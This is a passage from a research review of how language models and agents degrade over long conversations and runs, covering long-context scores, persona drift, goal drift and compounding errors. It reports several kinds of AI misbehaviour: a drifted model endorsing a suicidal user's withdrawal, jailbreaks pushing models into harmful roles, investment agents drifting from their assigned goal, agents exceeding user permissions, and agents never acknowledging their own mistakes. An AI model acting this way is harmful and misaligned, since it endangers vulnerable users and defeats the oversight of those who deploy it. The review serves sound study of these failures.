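Length probably explains little of this, because most of the tasks were short. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the models misread what the user wants rather than losing ability, which fits the small fall in aptitude. They report that a method aimed at these misreadings considerably reduces the loss in performance.

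### Long-context scores in 2026

These experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones are far better at finding information in long inputs. In a demanding retrieval test called MRCR v2, a long conversation contains eight very similar requests, and the model has to reproduce the answer to a particular one. The first three scores below come from *Long Context Benchmarks*, a March 2026 blog post, and the last two from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September launch announcement.

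| Model | Input length | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 million tokens | 24.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 512,000 to 1 million | 36.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 million | 76% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 512,000 to 1 million | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 512,000 to 1 million | 96.3% |

Between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens, Sol scored 91.5% and Astra 100%. In the next range, Sol's score fell by almost 18 points and Astra's by less than 4. For this kind of retrieval, accuracy now declines at nearly a million tokens rather than at tens of thousands, and the decline has become small.

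Accuracy still falls sharply on tasks that require more than retrieval. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on recall, on tracking a changing situation, and on learning a pattern from many examples. In one tracking task, a text describes a long series of swaps among cups on 100 tables, and the model must say where the three balls on one table ended up. As inputs grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, recall stayed almost level, but performance on the other two abilities fell by as much as 80%. At 512,000 tokens, even commercial models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 often did no better than simple guessing strategies on three of the tracking tasks.

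That decline is partly because a longer text contains more swaps, which makes the problem harder. A model that follows each relevant swap correctly 99% of the time will follow 10 without a mistake in 90% of cases, but 100 in only 37%. The researchers also told the models not to use code, although a short program could track the cups exactly. The commercial models in the test are a generation older than Astra, which may do better.

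Tallying many items is also difficult for models. GPT-5.4 accepts a million tokens and does very well on RULER, an older long-context test. But on *OOLONG-synth*, which requires models to combine information from across a document, its performance begins to fall at about 40,000 tokens, according to *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026).

### Length as a load

Length meets the first and fourth criteria for a damage variable better than any other candidate so far. Software can count the tokens in a context exactly at any moment, without waiting for a failure. The count rises throughout a session and falls only when somebody removes text, as the second criterion requires.

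Longer inputs can also improve accuracy. In the pattern-learning tasks in LEAPS, some models improved at first because a longer input gave them more examples, and got worse only as it grew further. Adding a missing document to the context also makes the answer more likely to be right, even though it lengthens the input.

Two contexts of equal length can also carry very different risks, so length fails the third criterion. In Chroma's test, shuffling the text or adding a single distractor changed accuracy. *General Decision Models* (2026) reports that three recent models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, were least accurate when the evidence was near the middle of the context. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), leading models did well on simple questions about 128,000-token inputs, but their scores fell sharply on harder questions about inputs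 of the same length.

The fifth criterion, a growth law that carries over to new conditions, is also unmet. At about a million tokens, scores on the same retrieval test range from 24.5% to 96.3%, depending on the model. GPT-5.4's decline at 40,000 tokens on one task would be a poor guide to its limit on another.

Length is better seen as a load on the model than as damage to it, much as a beam can bend under a heavy weight and straighten when the weight is removed, without any wear. Starting a new session completely removes the loss of accuracy because the old context is gone. If the user pastes the same million tokens into the new session, the model will have the same difficulty as before.

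This comparison works best for a document that the user needs the model to read. A long session also collects text that nobody needs, such as failed searches and abandoned answers. This text is more like damage, because it builds up through use and removing it does not take away any part of the task.

Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, found signs of such damage in search agents working on difficult questions. As the context grew, the agents increasingly gave up or offered a wrong answer that they admitted was uncertain, long before they reached the context limit. For one model, the researchers also measured the share of steps in which the agent made no progress. Among runs of similar length, these failures were usually more common when that share was higher, and they were also usually more common in longer runs when the share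 was similar.

Hard questions could explain part of this, because they cause both failed steps and failed answers. But such endings were also common when a model failed a question that it answered correctly in at least four out of five attempts. Those questions were within the model's ability, so something about the particular runs must have caused the failures.

### What a summary restores and loses

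An agent cannot simply start again in the middle of a task, because it would lose its progress. The usual compromise is compaction, in which the model summarises its context and continues from the summary. Xia and colleagues tried this with Qwen3.5, a large open model, on a set of hard search questions. They set different lengths at which the agent had to summarise:

| Summarise at | Correct | Gave up or wrong and unsure | No answer | Average tool calls |
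|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 35.0% | 53.4% | 0% | 21.7 |
| 64,000 tokens | 45.0% | 20.2% | 16.0% | 41.7 |
| 48,000 tokens | 45.2% | 7.2% | 26.4% | 50.6 |
| 32,000 tokens | 46.6% | 2.4% | 38.0% | 57.7 |

Summarising raised accuracy by at least 10 points, and the agent almost never gave up. It also more than doubled the number of tool calls at the shortest setting, and many runs reached the limit of 100 turns without an answer. The differences in accuracy between the three settings were small compared with the variation between runs.

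Much of the gain therefore comes from letting the agent search for longer. Asking it to continue without shortening the context reduced the share of runs that ended in giving up or an unsure wrong answer only from 53.4% to 53.0%. On an easier set of questions, summarising by length raised accuracy only from 56.2% to 56.8%.

Compaction, which replaces earlier text with a summary, is also only a partial fix for falling accuracy. OpenAI acknowledges that each compaction can leave out details, such as why an earlier attempt to fix a program failed. An agent that loses this information may repeat the attempt. If the summary contains a mistaken conclusion, the agent may be unable to check it once the original text is gone.

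Keeping more of the original input can therefore help, even though it makes the context longer. *EdgeBench* (2026) compared two versions of Claude Opus 4.8 on 42 long tasks, one with a context window of 200,000 tokens and the other with a million. Both could also use files, notes and compaction. The version with the larger window was 5.8 points ahead after two hours and still 4.4 points ahead after twelve. If length itself caused damage, the larger window should have put that version at a growing disadvantage.

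The best context length at which to summarise depends on the model and the task. Qwen3.5 benefited from summarising at 32,000 tokens, while Opus 4.8 did better with room for a million tokens. OpenAI has introduced an alternative for Astra in Codex, in which the model keeps notes from one context to the next and can search earlier contexts for anything the notes omit. This is closer to rejuvenation from a saved checkpoint, because the agent can work in a short context while the full record remains available.

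## Drift from the trained persona in long conversations

A long conversation can change how a language model behaves as well as how accurate it is. OpenAI's statement *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges than in long ones. For example, the model might correctly refer a user to a suicide hotline at the first mention of suicide, but many messages later give an answer that breaks its safety rules.

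OpenAI wrote that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. A conversation does not change the model's weights, so the cause must lie in the context and how the model responds to it.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, OpenAI has since reported that an updated GPT-5 is over 95% reliable in longer, more difficult conversations. Without a comparable figure for short conversations, readers cannot tell whether reliability still falls with length. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* announced further changes to help the model notice risk that emerges over time.

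To track such a decline from inside a model, researchers need something they can measure at every turn. The clearest attempt uses the model's persona. Developers train a chatbot to play a helpful and harmless assistant, and persona drift is a gradual move away from that character. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the character in a model's activations, much as researchers use persona vectors to look for single traits during fine-tuning.

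### A map of 275 roles

Lu and colleagues studied three open models: Gemma 2 27B from Google, Qwen 3 32B from Alibaba and Llama 3.3 70B from Meta. For each model they took four steps:

1. They listed 275 roles, from editor and consultant to ghost and oracle, with five instructions for playing each one.
2. The model answered the same 240 questions under each instruction, which gave 1,200 answers per role. One question was how it views people who take credit for others' work.
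3. Another model judged whether each answer played the role fully, partly or not at all, and the researchers discarded the answers that did not play it.
4. They averaged the activations from a middle layer over the remaining answers. The result, a long list of numbers, is the role vector.

They then used principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the role vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. The first 4 components accounted for 70% of the variance among role vectors in Gemma, compared with the first 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama. In ordinary chats, role components explained only 19% to 34% of the variance in activations. The rest probably reflects the content and grammar of the answers.

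The first component was nearly the same in all three models. Bards and ghosts were at one end, and consultants and reviewers at the other. The default assistant was 3% of the full range from the consultants' end.

To measure closeness to the assistant directly, Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as a difference between two averages:

axis = average activation as the default assistant − average of the fully played roles

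If v is this axis, scaled to length 1, and h is the average activation during a reply, the reply's position on the axis is h · v. A high value means the model is close to its usual character.

Pushing activations away from the assistant end of the axis made all three models more willing to adopt other identities. When told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, Qwen normally replied that Alibaba had developed it, but after the push it claimed to have been born in São Paulo.

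This may not be the only direction that represents the assistant. *Many Are My Names* (2026) uses a similar direction only as a measurement scale, without treating it as unique.

### Which conversations cause drift

Lu and colleagues had other AI models play the user to see how the position changes during a conversation. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects: coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI. They repeated this with three different models as the user, in case one had an unusual style.

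The models stayed close to the assistant persona in coding conversations and mostly stayed close in writing ones. They drifted much further in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. The messages that came before the points where the models were furthest from the persona included disclosures of emotional distress, demands that the model describe its own experience, and requests to write in a particular voice. Practical questions and well-defined tasks kept the models close to the persona.

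In one test conversation, a simulated user became attached to Llama and gradually withdrew from other people. Llama slowly drifted away from its trained persona. When the user spoke of leaving the world behind, Llama endorsed the idea and missed the suicidal meaning.

### How well position predicts harm

To measure how closely position and harm are related beyond a few striking conversations, Lu and colleagues combined the 275 roles with ten harmless questions to produce 2,750 openings. After each opening, they asked the model 440 harmful questions, each in a separate copy of the conversation. They then compared the model's position in its first reply with how often its second reply was harmful.

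The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, so position explained about 15% to 27% of the variation. Replies near the assistant end were very rarely followed by harmful ones. Further away, the role mattered as well as the distance. The model gave more harmful answers as a demon than as an angel, although both roles are about equally far from the assistant.

### Activation capping

The researchers also tried to stop drift while a model was running. Their method, activation capping, sets a minimum position τ (tau) and corrects any activation that falls below it:

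h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

Suppose the minimum is 5. If an activation's position is 7, the smaller of 2 and 0 is 0, so nothing changes. If its position is 3, the smaller of −2 and 0 is −2, so the formula adds 2v, which raises the position to 5 without changing anything else about the activation.

Lu and colleagues set the minimum at about the assistant's typical position and applied it to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They tested it on 1,100 jailbreaks that tell the model to play a harmful character. Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% with no overall loss on four tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. They chose these settings based on results from the same tests, so the benefit could be somewhat smaller on new ones.

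The evidence for long conversations is more limited. The researchers replayed a few harmful conversations with capping on, keeping the user messages the same. In the conversation with the attached user, Llama now recognised the suicidal remarks as signs of serious distress and suggested that the user contact other people.

### The latest message or the earlier position

A falling position could mean that each turn does a little lasting damage, or that the user's messages are becoming more unusual and the model is simply responding to each one.

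To find out what moves a model along the axis, Lu and colleagues converted 15,000 user messages per model into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then used these to try to predict where the model's next reply would fall on the axis. The latest message alone explained 53% to 77% of the variation in position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the position had moved since the previous reply.

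If drift accumulated, each user message would add to the existing position. The latest message would then predict the change in position well but the position itself poorly, because the position would also reflect all the earlier messages. The results were the opposite, so the position seems to depend mainly on what the user has just written.

The evidence is indirect, however, because successive messages resemble each other. If a user becomes steadily more distressed, the latest message also reflects how far the conversation has gone. A more direct test would use the model's previous position as an additional predictor or send the same message after different conversations. Lu and colleagues do not report the first test. Their harm experiment is similar to the second, and the opening did affect the later answer, but the instruction to play a role was still in the context.

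In one conversation, Qwen partly recovered from a jailbreak that was still in its context. The jailbreak had made it act as a broker of inside information, which put its position far from the assistant end. As the user then asked several ordinary how-to questions, the position gradually returned to normal. After that, Qwen refused half the time when asked how to get a fake passport, although it had consistently answered the earlier harmful questions.

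### Drift that settles and drift that grows

A simple equation separates drift that accumulates from drift that levels off:

x(t+1) = a · x(t) + c

Here x(t) is the drift after t turns, a is the share of it that carries over to the next turn, and c is the new drift that each turn adds. With c = 1 and no drift at the start, the results for three values of a are:

| Turns | a = 0 | a = 0.8 | a = 1 |
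|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 3.4 | 5 |
| 10 | 1 | 4.5 | 10 |
| 20 | 1 | 4.9 | 20 |
| 100 | 1 | 5.0 | 100 |

Suppose each turn adds an amount c = 1 to the drift, and a fraction a of the earlier drift remains. With a = 0.8, the drift settles at c/(1 − a) = 5, where each turn adds as much as fades away. The drift resembles accumulating damage only when a = 1, because then nothing fades and it grows without limit.

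Drift that levels off can still be dangerous. If a model starts giving harmful answers at a drift of 4, the drift in the middle column passes that level on the eighth turn and stays above it. A single reminder that lowers the drift from 5 to 3 helps only briefly, because about half of the improvement is gone three turns later. Keeping the drift below 4 requires either continued reminders or less new drift per turn.

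In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) applied a model of this kind to real measurements. At each turn, they calculated the KL divergence between a test model's next-token probabilities and those of GPT-4.1, which they used as the standard of goal-consistent behaviour. In one task, the models had to keep rewriting a passage as three formal bullet points while the user pressed for a chattier style. Over eight turns, the divergence fluctuated but did not grow steadily.

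The researchers then fitted a straight line to the change from each turn to the next. Converted to the equation above, their results for two Llama models are:

| Model | Reminders of the goal | Share carried over (a) | Level at which drift settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | No | −0.05 | 14.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Yes | −0.01 | 15.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | −0.43 | 20.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | −1.44 | 17.6 |

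Dongre and colleagues conclude that a restoring force pulls the models back towards an equilibrium. The larger model's result has a simpler explanation. Its carry-over is near zero, so the drift on one turn is almost unrelated to the drift on the next, and independent random numbers around a fixed average would give the same result. This agrees with the finding that position on the Assistant Axis depends mainly on the latest message.

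The value of −1.44 cannot describe long conversations, because it implies swings that get wider every turn. Eight turns provide only seven changes per conversation, too few for a reliable fit or to rule out slow accumulation. Reminders also slightly raised the larger model's estimated level in this task. They worked better in simulated customer-service conversations, where they reduced average divergence by 6% to 12% in three models.

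Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, provide some further support for settling. They had copies of the same model debate each other for 20 turns on controversial topics. The debates started alike, but each model's replies moved towards a characteristic style, and repeated runs ended in similar places. Their score for how distinct these end points are is less convincing, because two identical sets of end points would score 2, and four of the eight models scored below that.

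A conversation can settle into behavior far from the assistant persona. Ko and Geiping cite Anthropic's report that when two copies of Claude Opus 4 were left to talk freely, over 90% of their conversations turned to mutual gratitude and then to an exchange of symbols.

Other researchers have found a steadier decline. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes one study in which models departed from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation, and another in which several types of model systematically complied less as conversations grew longer, possibly because the original instruction gets a smaller share of the model's attention as the text grows. In some of this work, the models stopped behaving as a user had asked and returned to their default, whereas Lu and colleagues studied movement away from the default.

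### Persona drift in real coding sessions

Much longer conversations are a better test of whether drift accumulates. For *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions with coding agents, of 28 to 2,484 user turns. At several points in each session, they copied the context, asked the copy an unrelated question such as "What's your favorite programming language?", and then discarded the copy, so the question could not affect the session.

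Asked in a new chat which programming language it prefers, a model would typically reply that it has no preferences. After a long coding session, it might name Python and explain why. A judge model scored each answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like), and the researchers compared the score after a long session with the score after meaningless filler of the same length. They tested one long session on 23 models, and the two scores differed by at least 0.3 points in 17 of them.

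Across the 57 sessions, the drift was present at the first checkpoint, a tenth of the way through, and then declined slightly. Most of these tests used a fixed amount of text from each session, which could have hidden a build-up, but a repeat with the full text showed the same pattern. Scrambled text from the session, or text from an unrelated session, produced similar drift. The drift therefore appears to depend on the kind of text in the context rather than the history of the particular session.

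The 169 compactions in these sessions changed the drift by an average of only −0.03 points. A single reminder of about 78 tokens restored the usual manner in nearly all the models. It told the model that it was an AI without preferences and included an example of a short, plain answer. The reminder also raised the scores of models that had barely drifted, so it may work as a general instruction to sound like an assistant.

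The size of the effect is uncertain. The main judge found an average drift of 0.165 points across the sessions, but judges from other model families disagreed even on whether the average was positive. Recent models differed widely in a September 2026 extension. Claude Opus 5 drifted by 1.20 points, GPT-6 hardly drifted, and Claude Fable 5.1 was in between. Naming a favourite language is harmless in itself, so these scores do not measure a loss of safety.

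### Goal drift in agents

The best evidence that drift grows as a conversation gets longer comes from agents that stray from their assigned goal, which researchers call goal drift. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The agent's main goal was to reduce the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. It first had to pursue profit for a while, then recognise when to return to the main goal.

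All four models drifted more after longer profit phases. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed almost no drift after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens.

To test whether length itself caused the drift, the researchers replaced the profit phase with one message of equal length that repeated a single token, and most of the drift disappeared. In another test, they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with meaningless strings, and drift increased with the number of such replies. They conclude that agents tend to copy the pattern of their own earlier behaviour, although most of the correlations supporting this were not statistically significant. If they are right, drift builds up as examples of past behaviour accumulate in the context.

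*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models. It measured drift, in effect, as the share of the fund invested against the assigned goal, so the score could return to zero. Every model except GPT-4o mini stayed close to zero during 30 steps of pressure from news reports and colleagues' messages.

The newer models did less well when they took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash drifted further, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini returned to the assigned goal. A fresh model can therefore start drifting because of a transcript, which confirms that the problem lies in the context rather than in wear in the model.

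After a longer detour of 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten steps. Many other models invested new money correctly but did not sell the shares that GPT-4o mini had bought, so part of the drift remained in the portfolio, and deleting the conversation would not remove it.

Drift also depends on the task. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) studied agents that go beyond what a user has permitted. If an agent did so at least once on a task, it did so in about 83% to 86% of runs of that task. Other breakdowns are more erratic. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes a test in which agents run a vending-machine business. Capable models usually made a profit, but in some runs every model fell into a "meltdown" and rarely recovered. These breakdowns were not clearly related to how full the context was.

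### Position on the Assistant Axis as a damage variable

Position on the Assistant Axis clearly meets the first criterion for a damage variable, because anyone with access to the activations can measure it at every turn without waiting for a harmful reply. Few other candidates describe the state of a running conversation as directly.

Persona drift does not meet the second criterion for wear, because ordinary questions can bring a model back to the assistant end without repair. Drift is worth monitoring, but like an engine's temperature, it does not measure wear.

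The same position can also carry different risks, as the angel and the demon show, so the third criterion is at best partly met. The fourth is closer to being met, because the position in one reply helps to predict harm in the next. An operator therefore has some time to cap the activations or add a reminder, but not much, because a single new message can change the model's position a lot.

Lu and colleagues found similar axes and patterns of drift in three models, which is encouraging for the fifth criterion. However, they did not test reasoning models or the largest commercial ones, and developers have to recalculate the axis for each model. There is also no growth law to carry over, because the number of turns does not determine a model's position on the axis. To forecast drift, developers would have to predict what the user will write next.

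In goal drift, the number of earlier off-goal actions in the context is a better candidate for a quantity that accumulates. Software could count these actions before the agent makes a serious mistake, and the count falls only when somebody shortens or replaces the context. But the same 30 steps of off-goal history made some models drift further and had no lasting effect on GPT-5.1, so the count would need separate calibration for each model.

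## Errors in long agent runs

An agent that keeps to its character and its goal can still fail through an ordinary mistake, and a long task gives it more chances to make one. Suppose a task takes N steps, the agent gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the task. The chance of success is then

p^N

If each step independently has a 99% chance of success, the chance that every step succeeds falls below one half at 69 steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) treats this calculation only as a baseline, because real agents recover from some errors and make others as a result of earlier ones.

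The baseline has no wear-out. The agent has a 1% chance of a mistake at every step, so the hazard is constant and the Weibull shape parameter k is 1. Long runs fail more often than short ones only because they contain more steps.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same assumptions to calculate H, the number of steps that an agent can complete half the time:

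H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

An improvement from 99% to 99.9% per step looks small, but it raises H from 69 to 693.

An agent run would show wear if earlier events in the run made later steps riskier. Findings on whether this happens seem to conflict. In analyses of success rates on tasks of different lengths, the hazard fell as a task went on, but in experiments on single runs, errors led to more errors.

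### A half-life for AI agents

The best-known data on long tasks come from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. According to METR (2026), each model typically attempts each task eight times, and each attempt either passes or fails. METR compares the model's success rate with the time people need for the same task. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time.

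Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a task would take a person. The 50% horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, is then a half-life. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks should complete a quarter of two-hour tasks.

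The hypothesis also predicts horizons for other success rates. The 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32, times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data at the time, METR estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough, given the noise in the estimates. A constant hazard would make sense if a task consists of many small subtasks and failing any one of them means failing the task.

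People did better on long tasks than a constant hazard predicts. They succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks, which implies a success rate of about 6% on 12-hour tasks, but their actual rate was above 20%.

### The Weibull refit and Ord's change of view

Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard to rise or fall. The fitted shape parameter, k, was below 1 for every model, so the hazard fell. It was mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for people. More capable models had a lower hazard overall, but k was not clearly related to model size.

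If T is the 50% horizon, a Weibull curve gives this chance of success on a task of length t:

0.5^((t/T)^k)

The value of k matters most far from the 50% horizon:

| Task length | k = 1 | k = 0.6 | k = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One eighth of the 50% horizon | 92% | 82% | 73% |
| The 50% horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Eight times the 50% horizon | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

A low k therefore makes an agent more reliable on very long tasks but less reliable on short ones. With k = 0.6 and a 50% horizon of one hour, an agent would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of up to about 3 seconds, compared with 52 seconds for k = 1.

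In February 2026 Ord accepted, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, that the hazard probably falls. Ord was persuaded because k was significantly below 1 for every model. The better fit alone was not decisive, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well.

Claude Opus 4.5 had a long 50% horizon but only an average 80% horizon, so Ord expected it to have a low k, closer to that of humans. Its estimated k was instead similar to that of other models, possibly because there is little data for any one model.

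METR's own logistic curve fits about as well as the Weibull. In that model, the chance of success is

1 / (1 + (t/T)^β)

where β determines how quickly success falls with length. Hamilton found that each curve fitted better for seven models, and a combined analysis slightly favoured the logistic one. But the two curves differ greatly at high reliability. By Ord's account, the Weibull curve puts the 99% horizon at one twentieth of the logistic estimate, and the data cannot show which is right.

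### How a mix of tasks lowers the hazard

These analyses measure time by how long people need to do different tasks. Nobody recorded when each run went wrong. A model may fail more often on four-hour tasks than on one-hour tasks even if its risk of failure doesn't change during any of them.

Mixing easy and hard tasks can also make a constant hazard appear to fall, just as mixing weak and strong units in a batch does. Suppose half of all runs have a 1% chance of failure per step, and the other half have a 10% chance. The average hazard among the surviving runs is:

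| Steps completed | Average hazard |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5% |
| 10 | 3.5% |
| 20 | 2.2% |
| 50 | 1.1% |

After 50 steps, fewer than one in a hundred of the surviving runs are on a hard task, so the average failure rate is close to 1% even though no individual run has become safer. Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote, and it applies equally to the refit that later changed Ord's mind. The low k for people could have a similar cause, because METR's human results combine people of different ability.

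Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, found that if tasks vary in difficulty, a fitted k of 0.6 means only that k within a task is at least 0.6. Within-task values of 0.6, 1 and 2 could all produce exactly the same curve. In one simulation, every task had a constant hazard (k = 1), but the fitted k was 0.53.

Repeated attempts at the same task provide the missing information. If success rates decline slowly because tasks differ, two attempts at the same task should usually have the same result. Suppose the chance of success on a task of length t is

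exp(−Z (t/s)^k)

where Z is the task's difficulty and s is a constant. The chance that two independent attempts both succeed is the square of this, which simply doubles Z. A single attempt at an equally difficult task would have the same chance of success if the task were 2^(1/k) times as long. The horizon for two successes is therefore shorter than the ordinary one by a factor of 3.2 if k is 0.6, 2 if k is 1, and 1.4 if k is 2.

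Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no model with clear evidence of a k below 1. In an earlier version of the data, every estimate of k from attempts in separate batches was clearly above 1 for the five leading models. In a later version, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. Zhao also cites an analysis in which requiring four successes in a row shortened the horizon by a factor of about 2.4. A constant hazard would shorten it by a factor of 4, and 2.4 implies a k of about 1.6.

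A k above 1 would normally suggest wear, but it could also arise because human time is a poor measure of difficulty for a machine. An agent might always solve some one-hour tasks and never solve others. Repeated attempts at the same task would then agree perfectly, and the formula would give an infinite k although nothing had deteriorated. Shared infrastructure can also make attempts agree for reasons unrelated to the task, which raises the estimate too.

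There is good evidence that human time is an uneven measure of difficulty for AI systems. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty for the AI systems hardly rose between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes, but rose steadily outside that range. In METR's data, repeated attempts all had the same outcome in 83% of sets, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent. METR's data therefore do not establish that the hazard rises or falls within a run. To find out, researchers would have to observe the same task at several lengths.

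### Self-conditioning in a running sum

Sinha and colleagues designed a task in which they could observe every step. They gave a model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn.

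Even so, Qwen3-32B, the best model in this test, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. If its accuracy had been constant, it would have been roughly 95% per turn.

But accuracy fell as the task went on. The researchers scored each turn by whether the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so an old mistake did not automatically make a later turn wrong. For example, if the correct total is 40, the model has written 43, and the next word is worth −7, then 36 counts as correct.

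Longer contexts could explain the decline, since they can lower accuracy on their own. To separate the effect of length from that of errors, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With a completely correct history, accuracy was lower than on the first turn, which is an effect of length. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, which is the effect called self-conditioning.

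Larger models coped better with length but not with errors. Models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but did worse when it contained mistakes. A likely reason is that language models learn in training to continue a text in the way it has begun, so after a series of wrong sums, the most likely continuation may be another wrong one.

Versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering did not have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 was stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to complete the task instead of continuing a pattern, or that the models may work out each turn independently because the software removes their earlier reasoning from the context. The models' written reasoning did not refer to earlier answers. Asking ordinary models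 to reason step by step did not remove the effect.

The researchers also tried two remedies on ordinary models. Asking the model to check its earlier total on every turn gave mixed results, because the checks filled up the context and sometimes contained new errors. Keeping only the most recent turns in the context worked much better. This form of rejuvenation suits a running sum because each answer depends only on the previous total and the new word, but an agent repairing a large program may need information from hours earlier.

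A running sum is much simpler than most work people give to agents. Sinha and colleagues therefore looked through notes on failed runs from three agent tests. They estimated that about 20% of failures on general research questions, 33% in online shopping and 48% in simulated household tasks resembled self-conditioning. These figures are rough because they depend on someone's reading of why a run failed.

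### Why the two results can both be true

METR's data compare different tasks, while the running-sum experiment changes the history of one task. The average hazard across a set of tasks can fall over time because runs on the hard tasks fail early, even if an error makes another error more likely within the same run.

The experiments also measure different outcomes. METR counts failed tasks, while Sinha and colleagues count wrong steps, which an agent may still correct. Some of the more recent models in METR's data also reason before answering, like the Qwen3 models that showed no self-conditioning.

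The running-sum task is better evidence about wear. Its conditions use the same model, turn and next word, and differ only in the earlier answers. This is close to a fresh-copy test, and ordinary models fail it because they do worse after a history of errors than after a correct one.

### Errors that follow errors in real runs

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for the same pattern in realistic work. Their data contain 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and science, and they used these data to build a benchmark called TRAVERSE. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run. For software engineering and computer use, every step is also labelled as correct or incorrect.

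Errors came in clusters:

| Type of work | Next step wrong after a correct step | Next step wrong after a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 3.0% | 40.4% |
| Computer use | 5.3% | 58.1% |

Part of this could again come from mixing easy and hard tasks. If the runs in the earlier example, with error rates of 1% and 10%, continued after a mistake, a step would be wrong 9.2% of the time after a wrong step and 5.3% of the time after a correct one, even though no step influences the next. That is a factor of 1.7, far below the 11 to 14 in the real data. A more extreme mixture could produce a larger factor, so the data do not prove that one error causes another.

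Wang and colleagues cite a similar result for an older coding agent. Its edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall, but only 57.2% after one edit had failed. A difficult file could cause both the first failure and the later ones.

If only the previous step mattered, these errors would not accumulate for long. In the equation for drift in conversations, the share carried over from one step to the next would be 0.37 in software engineering and 0.53 in computer use. Within several steps, the share of wrong steps would settle at about 5% in software engineering and 11% in computer use. But older errors also seem to matter. Rahman and colleagues had language models judge whether each mistake was new or a consequence of an earlier one. The share of new mistakes fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last.

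An agent can take a correct step after a mistake without undoing the damage. After a first mistake, the agent went on to solve the task in only 30.5% of runs, and it never acknowledged the mistake in 38.5%.

Recovery varied widely with the type of work. Software agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time, because a failing test or an error message often exposed the problem. Computer-use agents usually noticed that something was wrong but solved the task only 19% of the time. Rahman and colleagues call the recovery findings directional because they rest on smaller samples than the rest of the study.

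### Clean, contaminated and failed runs

Wang and colleagues use a simple model to show why recovery matters so much. A run is in one of three states:

- A clean run becomes contaminated on each step with probability q.
- A contaminated run becomes clean again with probability r, or fails with probability b.
- A failed run stays failed.

They set q at 0.03 and b at 0.05 as illustrations, not measurements. If agents never recover (r = 0), about 11% of runs are still going after 100 steps, compared with about 64% if r is 0.25. The agents make first mistakes at the same rate in both cases, but with r = 0.25, a contaminated run has an 83% chance of becoming clean before it fails.

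The same numbers give the chance of failure on the next step, among runs that have not yet failed:

| Steps completed | No recovery (r = 0) | Recovery (r = 0.25) |
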